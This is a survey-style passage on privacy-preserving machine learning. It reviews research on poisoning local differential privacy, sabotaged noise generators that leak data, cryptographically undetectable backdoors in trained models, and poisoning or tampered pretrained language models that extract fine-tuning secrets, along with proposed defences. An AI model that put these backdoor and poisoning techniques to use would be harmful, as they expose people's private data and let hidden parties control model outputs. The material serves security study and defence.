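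The other two protocols produce more plausible errors. In optimised unary encoding, each user sends a list with a noisy tick or blank for every item. With the same settings, the attack raises an item's estimated share from 1 percent to about 17 percent. A fake user can also tick several target items in one report. In optimised local hashing, a hash function sorts the items into a few groups, and the user reports a noisy group number. If users choose their own hash functions, attackers can look for one that puts many target items in the same group.

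Cao and colleagues tested two defences on census data with 102 cities as the items. One, normalisation, adjusts the estimates so that none is negative and they add up to 100 percent. The other looks for sets of items that implausibly many users support together, and removes those users. The table shows how many percentage points the combined share of ten target cities rose when 5 percent of users were fake.

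| Protocol | No defence | Normalisation | Fake users removed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalised randomised response | 272 | 43 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Optimised unary encoding | 158 | 46 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimised local hashing | 118 | 43 | 118 | 43 |

Normalisation makes the results look reasonable, but the ten cities still gain more than two fifths of the total. Removing fake users worked perfectly for unary encoding because every fake report supported all ten targets. With local hashing, the attacker usually could not find a hash function that grouped all ten, so the fake users supported different subsets and escaped detection. When Cao and colleagues had the fake users of unary encoding support different subsets, those users also escaped detection, but the attacker gained less.

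The privacy noise was essential to these gains. In a related task, where the server only has to list the most popular items, fake users making up 5 percent of all users placed all ten targets in the top 15. When the fake users applied the noise honestly to a false item, they could not get any target onto the list, even at 10 percent of all users.

### Can the server find the fake users?

An honest user's report varies at random, and a forged one may vary too little. In unary encoding with 1,024 items and ε = 1, an honest report contains about 275 ticks, give or take 14. The fake users in Cao and colleagues' attack always send exactly 275, the number that looks most typical. Only about 3 percent of honest reports contain exactly 275 ticks, so if 5 percent of users are fake, the share of all reports with that number rises to almost 8 percent.

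Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy*, built a detector on this difference. Its F1 score was about 0.8 in most tests against the original attack, compared with about 0.3 for the earlier detector. When they varied the number of ticks in the forged reports to match honest ones, the new detector's score fell to zero on all three datasets.

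Their fallback is a test that detects an attack without identifying the fake users. Promoting some items inflates their estimated counts, so the larger counts may add up to more than the number of users. The test allows for noise and raises an alarm if the excess is too large. Half the trials contained an attack, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. With at least 5 percent fake users, the test was right in nearly every trial. With 1 percent, it was 98 and 88 percent accurate for two protocols on the largest dataset, and between 50 and 65 percent accurate in the other seven combinations of protocol and dataset. After an alarm, the operator must still repair the corrupted data, if possible, or collect it again.

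A correction that helps against one attack can make another worse. Li and colleagues found that forcing the estimates to be non-negative and to add up to 100 percent was the most useful step in recovering from an attack on item frequencies. Liao, Lin and colleagues studied questions such as how many people are between 30 and 40 years old in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Range Query Protocols* (2025). A common version of the same correction greatly amplified the attack on these queries, and each fake user had 5 to 10 times the influence of a normal one. Researchers are still extending these attacks to new statistics, most recently to the number of groups of three mutually connected people in a social network (*Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols*, 2026).

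### When noise gets in the attacker's way

Stronger privacy makes it easier for attackers to push an estimate as far as possible, but harder to push it to an exact value. *Fine-grained Poisoning Attack to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that wants a rival's income survey to produce a particular mean and variance. The attackers control what their fake users send, but not the noise in honest users' reports, which makes the final result miss the target. Weaker privacy (a larger ε) reduces that noise and makes the attack more precise.

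The effect was modest in their experiments, where 10 percent of users were fake. On data about retired employees' pay, the manipulated mean was within 2.2 percent of its target and the variance within 4 percent, even at ε = 0.1. But the attackers needed good estimates of the number of honest users and their true average, which they might get from earlier published results. The server can defend against the attack by estimating the mean from many random subsets of users, dividing the estimates into two clusters, and keeping the larger cluster. This helped when there were few fake users and the target was far from the truth, but with badly chosen subset sizes it made the result less accurate than using no defence.

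For most attackers, the choice of protocol matters more than this complication. *On the Robustness of LDP Protocols for Numerical Attributes* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared local differential privacy (LDP) methods for estimating the distribution of quantities such as age or income. Protocols in which the server chose the hash functions resisted manipulation better than those in which users chose them. Square Wave, which usually reports a number near the true one and smooths the combined results, also did well. This fits Cheu and colleagues' finding that a protocol is safer when users have fewer choices in the messages they send.

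The same study tested a detector that needs no prior knowledge of the data. The server estimates the distribution from the reports it received, simulates honest users with that distribution, and compares their reports with the real ones. For the protocols most in need of protection, with 5 percent fake users, the detector would rank an attacked survey as more suspicious than a clean one more than 92 percent of the time. Undetected attacks had little more effect than lying about one's data and then following the protocol. Limiting attackers to roughly that effect is a useful standard for a local system, because no analysis of the messages can distinguish such a liar from an honest person with unusual data.

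### Why local noise undermines robust aggregation

In training, the server averages gradients instead of yes-or-no answers, and it usually relies on robust aggregation to limit attackers' influence. Robust aggregation works only if honest updates are close together compared with the length of the true gradient. If the true gradient has length 10 and every honest update lies within a distance of 1 from it, a malicious update must point in nearly the same direction to blend in. But if honest updates lie as far as 100 from the true gradient, an update of length 50 in the opposite direction looks ordinary, and a few of them can reverse the training step.

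Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, worked out what local noise does to this condition. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the ordinary training method to which DP-SGD adds privacy. A Byzantine participant is one that may send anything at all.) Standard proofs that an aggregation rule is robust require

√(V + d·s²) / ‖g‖ ≤ k.

Here V is the natural variance of an honest update, summed over its coordinates, d is the number of parameters, and ‖g‖ is the length of the true gradient. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation s, given by the Gaussian mechanism's formula with a sensitivity of 2G/b, where G is the maximum gradient length and b is each client's batch size. The privacy budget for a single step is ε. The limit k depends on the rule and the share of malicious clients. Guerraoui and colleagues use minimum-diameter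 averaging as their main example because it has the highest limit of the rules they compare. This rule averages the group of updates that lie closest together, and its limit is (n − f)/(√8 · f) when f of the n clients are malicious.

The term d·s² depends on the model's size because noise is added to each of the d parameters. The total noise therefore grows with √d, while the true gradient can never be longer than G. A client can compensate with larger batches. Averaging over more examples reduces the effect of each one, so less noise is needed to hide it, but the batch size b has to grow in proportion to √d. For Krum and the median it has to grow with √(nd), so adding clients makes the requirement harder to meet.

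Guerraoui and colleagues conclude that for ResNet-50, a moderately sized image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, each client would need batches of more than 5,000 examples. That figure leaves out the constants. If they are included, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001 per step, a batch of 5,000 would satisfy the condition only if fewer than 2 percent of clients were malicious. Tolerating 10 percent would require a batch of about 31,000, which may be more examples than a phone holds. These figures also assume that the gradient always has its maximum length. Gradients usually shrink as a model improves, so the condition becomes harder to meet towards the end of training.

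The condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary, so a model that fails it has lost its guarantee but might still be safe. Guerraoui and colleagues also proved that, for a well-behaved class of training problems, the error after a fixed number of steps grows in proportion to d when clients add noise and does not depend on d when they don't. I read this as a result about noise more than about attackers, because the proof that the error must be this large uses an imaginary rule that always returns an honest client's update, so no attack takes place.

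Experiments by Guerraoui and colleagues show the two problems interacting. They trained a model with only 69 parameters to recognise phishing websites, using 11 clients, of which 5 could be malicious. With batches of 10, noise disrupted training even without an attack. With batches of 50, the model coped with either noise or an attack alone, but noise noticeably weakened its protection against the attack. With batches of 500, it coped with both together. They therefore describe the conflict as difficult, but not impossible, to resolve in practice.

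### Filters that keep the wrong updates

The condition concerns how far honest updates spread when everyone adds noise. A malicious client gains a further advantage by leaving out the noise, as the masking experiments with Krum suggested. Qi, Wang and Huang (2024), in *Towards the Robustness of Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested this with 100 clients, 15 percent of them malicious, and no filter on the server. Without privacy noise, a standard backdoor succeeded on 96 to 100 percent of triggered inputs across three image datasets. When all clients added noise, its success rate fell to between 3 and 17 percent.

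Qi and colleagues then had the attackers send noiseless updates equal in length to the honest, noisy ones. Most of an honest update's length comes from random noise, which cancels when the server averages many clients' updates, whereas the malicious updates all contribute to the backdoor. The attack's success rate returned to between 98 and 100 percent. The attack was easy to notice on two of the datasets, because accuracy on ordinary inputs fell to 50 percent on one and to 10 percent, no better than guessing, on the other. On MNIST, it fell only from about 98 percent to 91.5 percent. The earlier resistance to the attack had therefore depended on the attackers following the privacy rules.

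Existing robust rules can make matters worse by discarding honest noisy updates as outliers, as Krum often did. Qi and colleagues propose a filter that averages all the numbers within each update. The positive and negative noise in an honest update nearly cancels, while an enlarged malicious update tends to have a larger average. They report that this filter kept the model accurate and resistant to the backdoor. However, it depends on the numbers in a malicious update cancelling less completely, and an attacker who knew about the filter would try to make them cancel.

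### How much can a better rule recover?

Guerraoui and colleagues analysed existing rules, so their results left open whether a new one could avoid the conflict. In *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) proved that if clients must protect their own data and the result must withstand a given number of malicious clients, no algorithm can reduce the finished model's error below a certain minimum. That minimum includes error due to malicious clients alone, error due to privacy alone, and a further amount from having to deal with both.

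Malicious clients can cause error even without privacy noise. For example, five hospitals each report an average, and one of them may be lying. Four report 0 and one reports 10. If the hospital reporting 10 is lying, the honest average is 0. If one of the others is lying, the honest average is 2.5. The server sees the same five reports in both cases, so any answer it gives will be off by at least 1.25 in one of them. The proof handles the interaction with privacy by turning any private and robust algorithm for many clients into a private algorithm run by a single trusted party. Known limits on the accuracy of single-party private algorithms therefore apply to the many-client algorithm too.

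Allouah and colleagues also gave a rule that comes close to the minimum. Older rules use the total distance between updates, which in a large model consists mostly of noise. The new rule selects the group of clients whose updates vary least in their most variable direction. Suppose 100 clients each add noise of standard deviation σ to a million parameters. The noise in one update is about 1,000σ long, but even in their most variable direction, the 100 updates vary by only about 100σ. Attackers who want to blend in have to stay within the smaller figure, which is also roughly how much noise remains in the honest clients' average. They can still do damage, but not much more than the noise already does. The drawback is that, with 10 malicious clients among 100, an exact search would have to compare about 17 trillion groups.

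Cheu and colleagues also found a local protocol for averaging gradients in which attackers have about 1/ε times the influence of people who only lie about their data, up to logarithmic factors, however many parameters the model has. The error from honest users' noise still grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters. A larger model therefore increases the error under local privacy, but it need not give each attacker more influence.

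*DP-BREM* (2023) avoids much of the conflict by having a trusted server add the noise after it has robustly combined the clients' exact updates. Each update is the client's momentum, a running average of its recent gradients, rather than its latest gradient alone. If each round keeps 90 percent of the previous average, and the random variation is independent between rounds, that variation shrinks to about 23 percent of its original size. This brings honest updates closer together, as robust aggregation requires. In experiments on three image datasets, the method was more accurate than earlier combinations of differential privacy and robust aggregation with the same privacy guarantee, and it withstood the strongest known attacks. The guarantee protects single training examples, not everything a client holds.

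### With a trusted server, robustness helps privacy

Theorists studying central privacy had meanwhile reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2009) argued that estimators designed to resist bad data make excellent starting points for private ones. A robust estimate hardly changes when one record does, so it needs little noise. The paper's method proposes a limit on how much one record could change the answer for the given dataset, privately checks that the limit holds with a margin, and releases a noisy answer only if it does.

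A more general conversion works on almost any robust estimator. It gives each possible answer a score, which is the number of records that would have to change before the estimator gave that answer. It then chooses an answer at random with probability proportional to e^(−ε · score/2). Changing one record changes every score by at most 1, so the result is ε-differentially private.

One example is the median bill of 1,001 hospital patients. Moving the median by k places in the ranking requires changing k bills, so an answer k places from the true median has a score of k. At ε = 0.5, each extra place multiplies an answer's probability by 0.78. If the bills are evenly spaced, the published figure will be within 12 places of the true median about 95 percent of the time. If an attacker replaces 20 bills with forgeries, the median shifts by at most 20 places, however extreme the amounts, so the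 published figure will usually be within 32 places of the original median. The same method would work badly for the mean, because a single forged bill of $100 million would raise it by about $100,000.

In *Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation*, Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues (2023) used a conversion of this kind to obtain private estimators with nearly the best possible accuracy for many problems with large numbers of variables. The conversion may require too much computing to be practical in general, but they found efficient versions for some important cases, including estimating the mean and covariance of Gaussian data. The resulting estimators are also robust to corrupted records.

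The reverse conversion, from privacy to robustness, follows from group privacy if the estimator is already extremely reliable. Suppose an estimator with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 gives a badly wrong answer once in a million runs on clean data. After an attacker changes 100 records, the probability of a badly wrong answer is at most e^10 times as high, or about 2 percent.

Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou (2023), in *From Robustness to Privacy and Back*, made the connection precise for problems with few variables. The best ε-private estimator is essentially as accurate as the best estimator facing an attacker who corrupts about 1/ε records, or around 10 records at ε = 0.1. The result equates the difficulty of the two problems, and the number of corrupted records does not grow with the dataset, so it is compatible with the weak protection that private training gave against hundreds of poisoned documents.

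### Why the two findings agree

In the central arrangement, differential privacy makes the published result insensitive to any one person's data, including an attacker's record. In the local arrangement, it makes each honest person's message insensitive to that person's data. The server must partly correct for this insensitivity to learn anything, and the correction also magnifies forged messages.

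Whether the noise is added before or after robust estimation also matters. A trusted server can run a robust estimator on exact data, where honest records are close together and strange ones stand out, and then add noise scaled to the small effect one record can still have on the result. With local noise, each person has to hide their entire record before it is compared with the others, so the noise is much larger and the robust estimator has to work on noisy records. Guerraoui and colleagues' condition fails for this reason, even though the same kinds of estimator are useful to a trusted server.

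Central noise is therefore the safer choice against dishonest participants, but it requires all participants to trust the server with their exact data. Cheu and colleagues recommend cryptography that imitates a trusted server, or software that attests that a device ran the privacy code. Ordinary secure aggregation is not enough for robust training because it hides the updates the server needs to compare. A second version of *DP-BREM* combines updates robustly and generates the noise inside a cryptographic protocol. It keeps the clients' data private even from a malicious server, but still relies on the server to combine the updates correctly.

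## Can the noise itself carry a hidden flaw?

The analysis so far assumes that when participants or servers add genuine noise, their software draws it from the stated distribution. The software can fail to do this by accident, because computers store most numbers only approximately, or because somebody has deliberately altered the noise generator. Some of these flaws leak the data that the noise should protect. Others don't leak data but let somebody control what the finished model does.

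### Leaks through rounding

Gaussian and Laplace distributions cover every real number, but a computer can store only a limited set of numbers, which are denser near zero. Adding noise to two different true values therefore produces two different sets of possible results. If the hospital publishes its noisy count with all its decimals, and that exact figure could come from a true count of 130 but not 131, anyone who knows how the software works can rule out 131, even though the noise was as large as the formula requires. An outcome that is possible with one database and impossible with its neighbour breaks the guarantee for every finite ε, unless δ is large enough to cover it.

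Mironov (2012), in *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy*, discovered this flaw in the textbook method for generating Laplace noise. It affected all four general-purpose differential privacy systems publicly available at the time, and a few queries were enough to exploit it. Jin, McMurtry and colleagues (2021), in *Are We There Yet?*, found similar flaws in the Gaussian generators of the Go programming language and two Python libraries, NumPy and PyTorch. They tried to tell whether a noisy count from 1,000 credit records included one particular person. With Go's generator, they could get an answer from the decimals at least 76 percent of the time, and at least 99 percent of those answers were right. With NumPy's and PyTorch's, they could get an answer between 2 and 93 percent of the time, depending on the settings.

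They also attacked single steps of DP-SGD, acting as a federated server that receives a client's noisy gradient. The success rate of over 92 percent that Sun and He cite comes from this test, but it applies to an unusual batch in which all the images showed the same digit. The attacker had to tell whether an image of a zero had replaced one of them. When the batch contained a mixture of digits and the new image resembled the others, the attacker did no better than guessing. Adding more noise made the attack more successful, because large values fall in ranges where the computer can represent fewer numbers.

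Mironov's remedy is to cut off extreme results and round the rest to a coarser grid. IBM's open-source library diffprivlib implements this method, although Jin and colleagues note that it sacrifices some privacy and accuracy. Canonne, Kamath and Steinke (2020), in *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy*, instead draw the noise from whole numbers, which a computer can store exactly. When Jin and colleagues used this discrete noise in DP-SGD on MNIST, the model was as accurate as with ordinary noise, provided they rounded the gradients finely enough. Rounding can also affect the calculation before any noise is added. Sun and He cite a study in which errors in addition let one record change a sum by more than the assumed sensitivity, so the program added too little noise.

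Discrete noise can also leak through the time it takes to draw. Jin and colleagues found that two programs took longer to draw larger values, so anyone who timed them could estimate how much noise they had added. In a test on a sum of credit values, the attackers identified the right one of two databases 69 percent of the time at ε = 1 and up to 99.65 percent of the time at larger values of ε, up to 10. These figures do not show that timing helped, because an attacker who ignored it and chose the database whose true sum was closer to the published one would be right 70 percent of the time at ε = 1 and 99.7 percent at ε = 10. The leak is still worth closing because the time taken was clearly linked to the noise. Operators can make every draw take the same time, which lengthened the calculation by about 10 percent, or draw the noise in advance.

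### Noise in thin layers

Random number generators have been deliberately sabotaged before. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) recount in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* how the US National Security Agency (NSA) pushed for a standard to include a generator called Dual EC. Cryptographers had raised concerns by 2005, but the security company RSA still made it the default in one of its libraries. Documents leaked in 2013 confirmed that the NSA had a programme to weaken encryption standards.

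Sun and He's substitute for Gaussian noise could reach a server through a closed-source library. The library never receives the data, so it doesn't need suspicious access to files or the network.

The construction, called the Gaussian pancake mechanism, is easiest to picture in two dimensions. If you plot many draws of genuine Gaussian noise, you get a smooth cloud that is densest in the middle. The sabotaged noise forms a cloud of the same overall shape, but its points gather in thin parallel layers with almost empty gaps between them, like a stack of pancakes seen from the side. The noise is ordinary along the layers, and the pattern appears only in the single direction that runs across them, which is the secret key.

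In two dimensions, anyone would notice the layers. Suppose instead that the hospital publishes noisy counts for 4,096 diagnosis codes, with a stated ε of 0.5 and δ of 10⁻¹⁰, which gives the noise in each count a standard deviation of 12.8. In the secret direction, the layers are 0.25 apart and each is about 0.0001 thick. Adding one patient raises one count by 1, which typically moves the whole stack by about 0.016 in that direction. This is tiny compared with the noise, but more than 150 times the thickness of a layer. A key holder who knows all the other records can calculate where the layers would lie with and without the patient, then check which stack contains the published result. (The figures in this example are calculated from the paper's formulas, using settings from its experiments.)

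Someone without the key sees nothing unusual. Even one degree away from the secret direction, noise from the other dimensions blurs the layers into a smooth bell curve. The probability that a random direction falls within one degree of the secret one is less than 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

A tester might find a better method than guessing, so Sun and He rely on a proof. Any feasible way to distinguish the layered noise from Gaussian noise would also give an efficient quantum algorithm for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One such problem is estimating the shortest distance between two grid points. Cryptographers believe no such algorithm exists, and much of post-quantum cryptography relies on that belief. The proof holds even if the tester collects many outputs, provided their number grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of dimensions. It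 also requires the direction to be chosen at random and limits how thin and how widely spaced the layers can be.

The proof describes what happens as the number of dimensions grows, so it does not establish exactly how hard detection is with 256 or 4,096 dimensions. Sabotage of a single count cannot be hidden this way, because there is only one direction to examine. Training a model with millions of parameters is therefore much more exposed to this kind of tampering than publishing a simple statistic.

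### What the key holder can learn

Sun and He calculated a lower limit on the real ε against the key holder, for a record that moves the layers by a quarter of the gap between them. The limit was above 10,000 in every setting they plotted, even with δ as large as 0.1. In the hospital's example, a typical patient moves the layers by about a sixteenth of the gap, which gives a limit of about 3,000. At either value, the patients have no meaningful protection against the key holder.

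They then measured how often the key holder could tell which of two neighbouring databases had produced an output. The stated ε ranged from 0.125 to 1, and with genuine Gaussian noise at these values, any guesser would be right at most about 53 percent of the time. With histograms of 256 to 65,536 categories, the key holder was right close to 100 percent of the time when the layers were thin. The success rate fell almost to chance when the layers were a hundred times thicker, because one record then moved the stack by little more than the thickness of a layer.

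For DP-SGD, Sun and He tested single training steps of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with 2 to 39 million parameters. The key holder was right in 93 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the settings, and in at least 99 percent when the layers were closer together. A small network trained on MNIST leaked less once training was complete, because replacing one image then typically changed the gradient by only about 0.000003, compared with 0.32 at the start.

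In these trials, the key holder saw the noisy gradient from one step and knew both candidate batches. A federated server that receives noisy updates from clients is in a similar position if it can narrow down what a client holds. Someone with only the finished model sees the combined result of thousands of steps, without the exact intermediate gradients. Sun and He leave an attack on the whole of DP-SGD to future work.

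The layered noise took 50 to 150 percent longer to draw than ordinary noise, a visible sign of the sabotage that the proof does not cover. Sun and He argue that a user with no honest version for comparison would blame the delay on the hardware or the programming, and that a determined supplier could make the code faster.

### Rotating the noise

The key is useful only if the layers face the direction the key holder expects. Sun and He therefore suggest that the server keep the length of the noise vector it receives but replace its direction with a random one. This removes sabotaged noise's alignment with the key but leaves the distribution of genuine Gaussian noise unchanged, because such noise is equally likely to point in any direction, whatever its length. The extra computation is small, since it grows in proportion to the number of dimensions.

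This remedy still needs a random number generator to choose the new direction. If the same supplier provides that generator, the supplier can hide the flaw there instead. Sun and He recommend drawing the length and the direction from different libraries, which helps only if the attacker has not compromised both. Rotation also does not change the vector's length, so it cannot fix a generator that produces too little noise, although an ordinary test would reveal that problem.

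Alternatively, a second server can add its own noise before publication. If that noise is genuine and the second server does not cooperate with the attacker, this restores the full guarantee but raises the typical error by 41 percent. When several servers each add noise to a shared total, the honest servers' noise provides similar protection. Suppose three of ten servers unknowingly run the sabotaged library and a fourth helps the key holder. The other six still add genuine noise, with a combined standard deviation 2.4 times that of a single share. Without the sabotage, nine genuine shares would protect the total, and their combined standard deviation would be 3 times that of a single share. This protection depends on secure aggregation, because a group of servers large enough to uncover individual contributions could attack each sabotaged contribution separately.

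### Why testing the output is not enough

Testing a noise generator's output can reveal a fault but cannot certify that the generator is sound. Layered noise would pass any feasible test, even with more outputs or a better statistical method. Sun and He conclude that no closed-source differential privacy software is safe for production use, even if it has passed an audit.

That conclusion is right for an organisation that must treat its supplier as a possible attacker. An organisation that trusts its supplier but worries about honest mistakes can still learn a lot from testing, since the rounding flaws were detectable from outputs alone. Open source code makes deliberate sabotage harder to hide, but only if somebody competent reads it and the organisation runs the version that person read.

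*Efficient Public Verification of Private ML via Regularization* (Bell, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about companies that offer private training as a service. Here the noise is genuine, and the hidden flaw is in the service's program. The program follows the private training method unless the submitted data contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. If they do, it abandons the method and can hand over the training data. An auditor could submit any number of datasets and examine every resulting model without finding the flaw, because triggering it would require forging a signature. The paper describes a similar flaw in a service that answers questions with a finished model.

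This argument needs a weaker assumption than the one behind the layered noise, only that secure digital signatures exist. However, the attacker needs more access, because the sabotaged program handles the raw data, which a sabotaged noise library never receives. Layered noise weakens every release, including those that the key holder only reads, while the signature has no effect until somebody uses it. Reading the source code could expose either flaw. Bell and colleagues respond by having the company prove during training that it is following the private method.

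### Flaws that change what a model does

With layered noise, the model makes normal predictions, and the victims are the people in the training data. Tampered randomness can instead give somebody control over the predictions without revealing any data.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan-approval model. One of the methods studied in the paper, random Fourier features, passes each application through many randomly chosen functions and then trains only a final layer that combines their results. A dishonest contractor can follow this method exactly, on the bank's data, and tamper only with the random numbers that determine the functions. The contractor draws these numbers from a distribution closely related to the one Sun and He later used, and keeps a secret key.

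The resulting model is as accurate as an honestly trained one. If the same kind of lattice assumption holds, the bank cannot find the backdoor even by inspecting all the model's parameters and training data. Yet the contractor can reverse the decision on any application by making a small change to it. Goldwasser and colleagues built a similar backdoor for neural networks with one hidden layer, based on a different assumption, that a faint pattern in noisy data is hard to find. Anyone who sees one altered application next to the original can use either backdoor by making the same change to other applications.

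Even a proof that the contractor ran the right program on the right data would not rule out this tampering unless it also covered the random numbers. The client could supply those numbers, or several parties could generate them together in a way that keeps them random if at least one party is honest.

An attacker who poisons data only through its labels cannot achieve the same secrecy. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who label some training examples according to a secret rule, so that the model learns to recognise the trigger. If training can learn the rule from those labels, a defender with the same number of correctly labelled examples can run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for any feasible program to learn, training cannot install it. In Kaneko's tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters,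 the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

Kaneko's proof does not imply that such backdoors are easy to find, since a defender may have no examples of the trigger. The proof also assumes that the training randomness is independent of the secret rule. DP-SGD meets this condition if its noise is genuine, but may not if someone has tampered with the noise generator. So even an organisation that checks its training data carefully needs to know where its random numbers come from.

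### Generators that overstate safety

A faulty generator can also leave the model unchanged and make its predictions look safer than they are. Dahiya and colleagues studied randomised smoothing, a method for certifying that small changes to an input cannot change the model's answer. It adds Gaussian noise to the input thousands of times and records how often the model gives each answer. If the most common answer has a share p₁ and the next a share p₂, the method certifies all changes up to a distance of

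(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

With σ = 0.25, a vote of 90 to 10 percent certifies a distance of 0.32, and a vote of 99 to 1 percent certifies 0.58. Noise with the wrong shape may cover too little of the space around the input, making the vote more lopsided than it should be.

Dahiya and colleagues altered a widely used random number generator and certified 500 CIFAR-10 images. The strongest version of the attack overstated the safe distance for one image by a factor of 81. Among images that kept the same predicted class, it more than doubled the distance for 18 percent. A subtler version did so for 5 percent and overstated the distance by at most a factor of 18. Accuracy stayed close to normal, so a user who checked only the predictions would have had little reason to suspect tampering.

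The paper describes these attacks as very hard to detect with NIST's standard tests for random number generators, but this depends on how much output the tester examines. Three of the tests caught every altered generator when run on a million bits at a time. NIST expects a good generator to pass at least 980 of 1,000 runs, and the two subtlest versions passed between 233 and 805. However, NIST recommends a minimum of only 100 bits for these three tests, and the subtlest attacks became detectable only above 100,000 bits. A separate test on 5,000 finished Gaussian values also missed one of the altered generators.

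More testing would therefore have exposed this sabotage, but not layered noise. The random bits behind layered noise could be flawless and pass tests of any length, because the flaw enters when the software turns those bits into what should be Gaussian values. Dahiya and colleagues argue that machine learning also needs tests of the finished distribution. They expect that attacks like theirs could work against differential privacy, but they did not try one.

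### Could tampered noise plant a backdoor through DP-SGD?

None of these papers shows that tampering with the noise in DP-SGD can plant an undetectable backdoor in a large network, so the question is open. Sun and He's experiments used networks with millions of parameters, but they measured leaked data, not changes in the models' behaviour. Dahiya and colleagues tampered with noise only after training.

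Goldwasser and colleagues' backdoors do change behaviour, but they lie in random parameters that training never adjusts. Training a large network usually starts from random parameters and changes nearly all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether a backdoor hidden in the starting values could survive training. They do show how to make any network resist further training, which would preserve a backdoor in it, but this requires rebuilding the network, not just tampering with its random numbers.

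DP-SGD makes the question harder to settle because it draws new noise at every step. This gives a dishonest supplier many more opportunities to interfere, but genuine noise could also disrupt a backdoor planted at the start. Planting a backdoor is also harder than leaking data, which only requires noise with a pattern that the key holder can recognise later. The noise for a backdoor must move the parameters in a direction that produces the desired behaviour, and that direction depends on a model and a dataset that the supplier may never see.

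## Can an attack on training weaken the privacy guarantee?

A sabotaged noise generator leaks data because the software no longer runs the mechanism that the privacy proof describes. But even when every program runs as intended, an attacker can make a model reveal more about other people's records by poisoning the training data or tampering with the model before training starts. Differential privacy limits how much such an attack can reveal, but leakage can still rise to that limit, which is often far above the leakage seen in ordinary tests.

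### Poisoned records that expose other people's

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has a copy of the record, but its presence in the data may be sensitive, for example if everyone in the dataset took part in a drug trial. *Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers can make this much easier by adding a few records of their own to the training data.

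Suppose an attacker wants to find out whether a model trained on a particular photograph of a ship. An ordinary model gives "ship" a very high confidence either way, because it has trained on many other ships. The attacker therefore adds copies of the photograph with a wrong label to the training data. These train the model not to label the image a ship, but the genuine record counteracts them if it is also present. In one example, the model's confidence in "ship" was at least 99.98 percent with or without the genuine record. After 16 mislabelled copies were added, it was at most 2.4 percent without the record and as high as 28.5 percent with it, so any confidence above 2.4 percent revealed that the record was in the training data. Correctly labelled copies would not have helped, because the model would then have memorised the photograph with or without the genuine record.

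On CIFAR-10, eight mislabelled copies of a target raised the detection rate from 7 to 59 percent, at a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent. The increase was largest for the records that had seemed safest. For the 5 percent of images hardest to detect, four copies raised the detection rate from 0.1 percent, which is no better than chance, to 43 percent. The rate changed little for images that were already easy to detect. A privacy test on clean data can therefore badly underestimate the risk to people with ordinary records.

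An attacker who supplies half of the training data can make the model reveal more about all the other records at once. In one experiment with this attack, false labels raised the average detection rate from 9 to 16 percent. Two hospitals, for example, might train a joint model through a cryptographic protocol that hides each hospital's records from the other. The protocol does not hide what the finished model reveals about those records, and one hospital can make the model reveal more by submitting false labels.

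The effect does not even require training. *TabPATE* (2026) studied models that classify new cases from labelled examples supplied along with the question. Adding 20 mislabelled copies of a target raised the attack's average AUC from 0.73 to 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the attack ranks a record that is present above one that is absent, so guessing scores 0.5.)

### Secrets the attacker has never seen

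Poisoning can also help an attacker extract unknown text from the training data. Tramèr and colleagues hid a six-digit number in a language model's training data. Adding 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find it from 9,018 to 230.

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, 2026) took this much further. The attacker knows only the form of a record, such as a sentence that gives somebody's social security number. The attacker contributes decoys with the same form but random numbers, designed so that training makes the model treat those numbers as unlikely. When the model also trains on the real record, the true number stands out as the one likely completion. When the attacker could only contribute data, the attack extracted up to 86 percent of the secrets from language models.

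In federated learning, where the attacker also controls a client's training, one malicious client among ten was enough for the attack to succeed. The share of secrets that the model gave a probability above 50 percent rose from at most 7 percent to between 83 and 100 percent, depending on the model. Scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the attack. The centralised experiments trained models for 20 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation, so these rates may not carry over to models that see each record only once or twice.

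### Pretrained models that store fine-tuning data

Many organisations download a pretrained model and fine-tune it (continue its training) on their own data. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that whoever supplies the model can tamper with it so that it captures that data during fine-tuning.

Their method exploits how a single unit of a neural network learns. The unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant, and passes on the result if it is positive. When one training record activates the unit, the gradient for the weights is the record multiplied by some number, and the gradient for the constant is that number, so dividing the first by the second recovers the record. Feng and Tramèr used such units as traps, setting the weights so that few records would activate each trap and the first update would switch it off. The record then stayed in the weights through thousands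 of later steps. They recovered dozens of images and sentences from fine-tuned models, although the traps lowered the models' accuracy somewhat.

Feng and Tramèr studied fine-tuning that changes the whole model. Many developers instead use LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. *MineGrad* (2026) shows that an attacker who tampers with both the model and the LoRA modules can still recover private data. The backdoor in *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) can reconstruct thousands of examples from federated fine-tuning of language models. This backdoor works when LoRA adapts the rest of the model, but the layer that memorises the data must be trained without LoRA.

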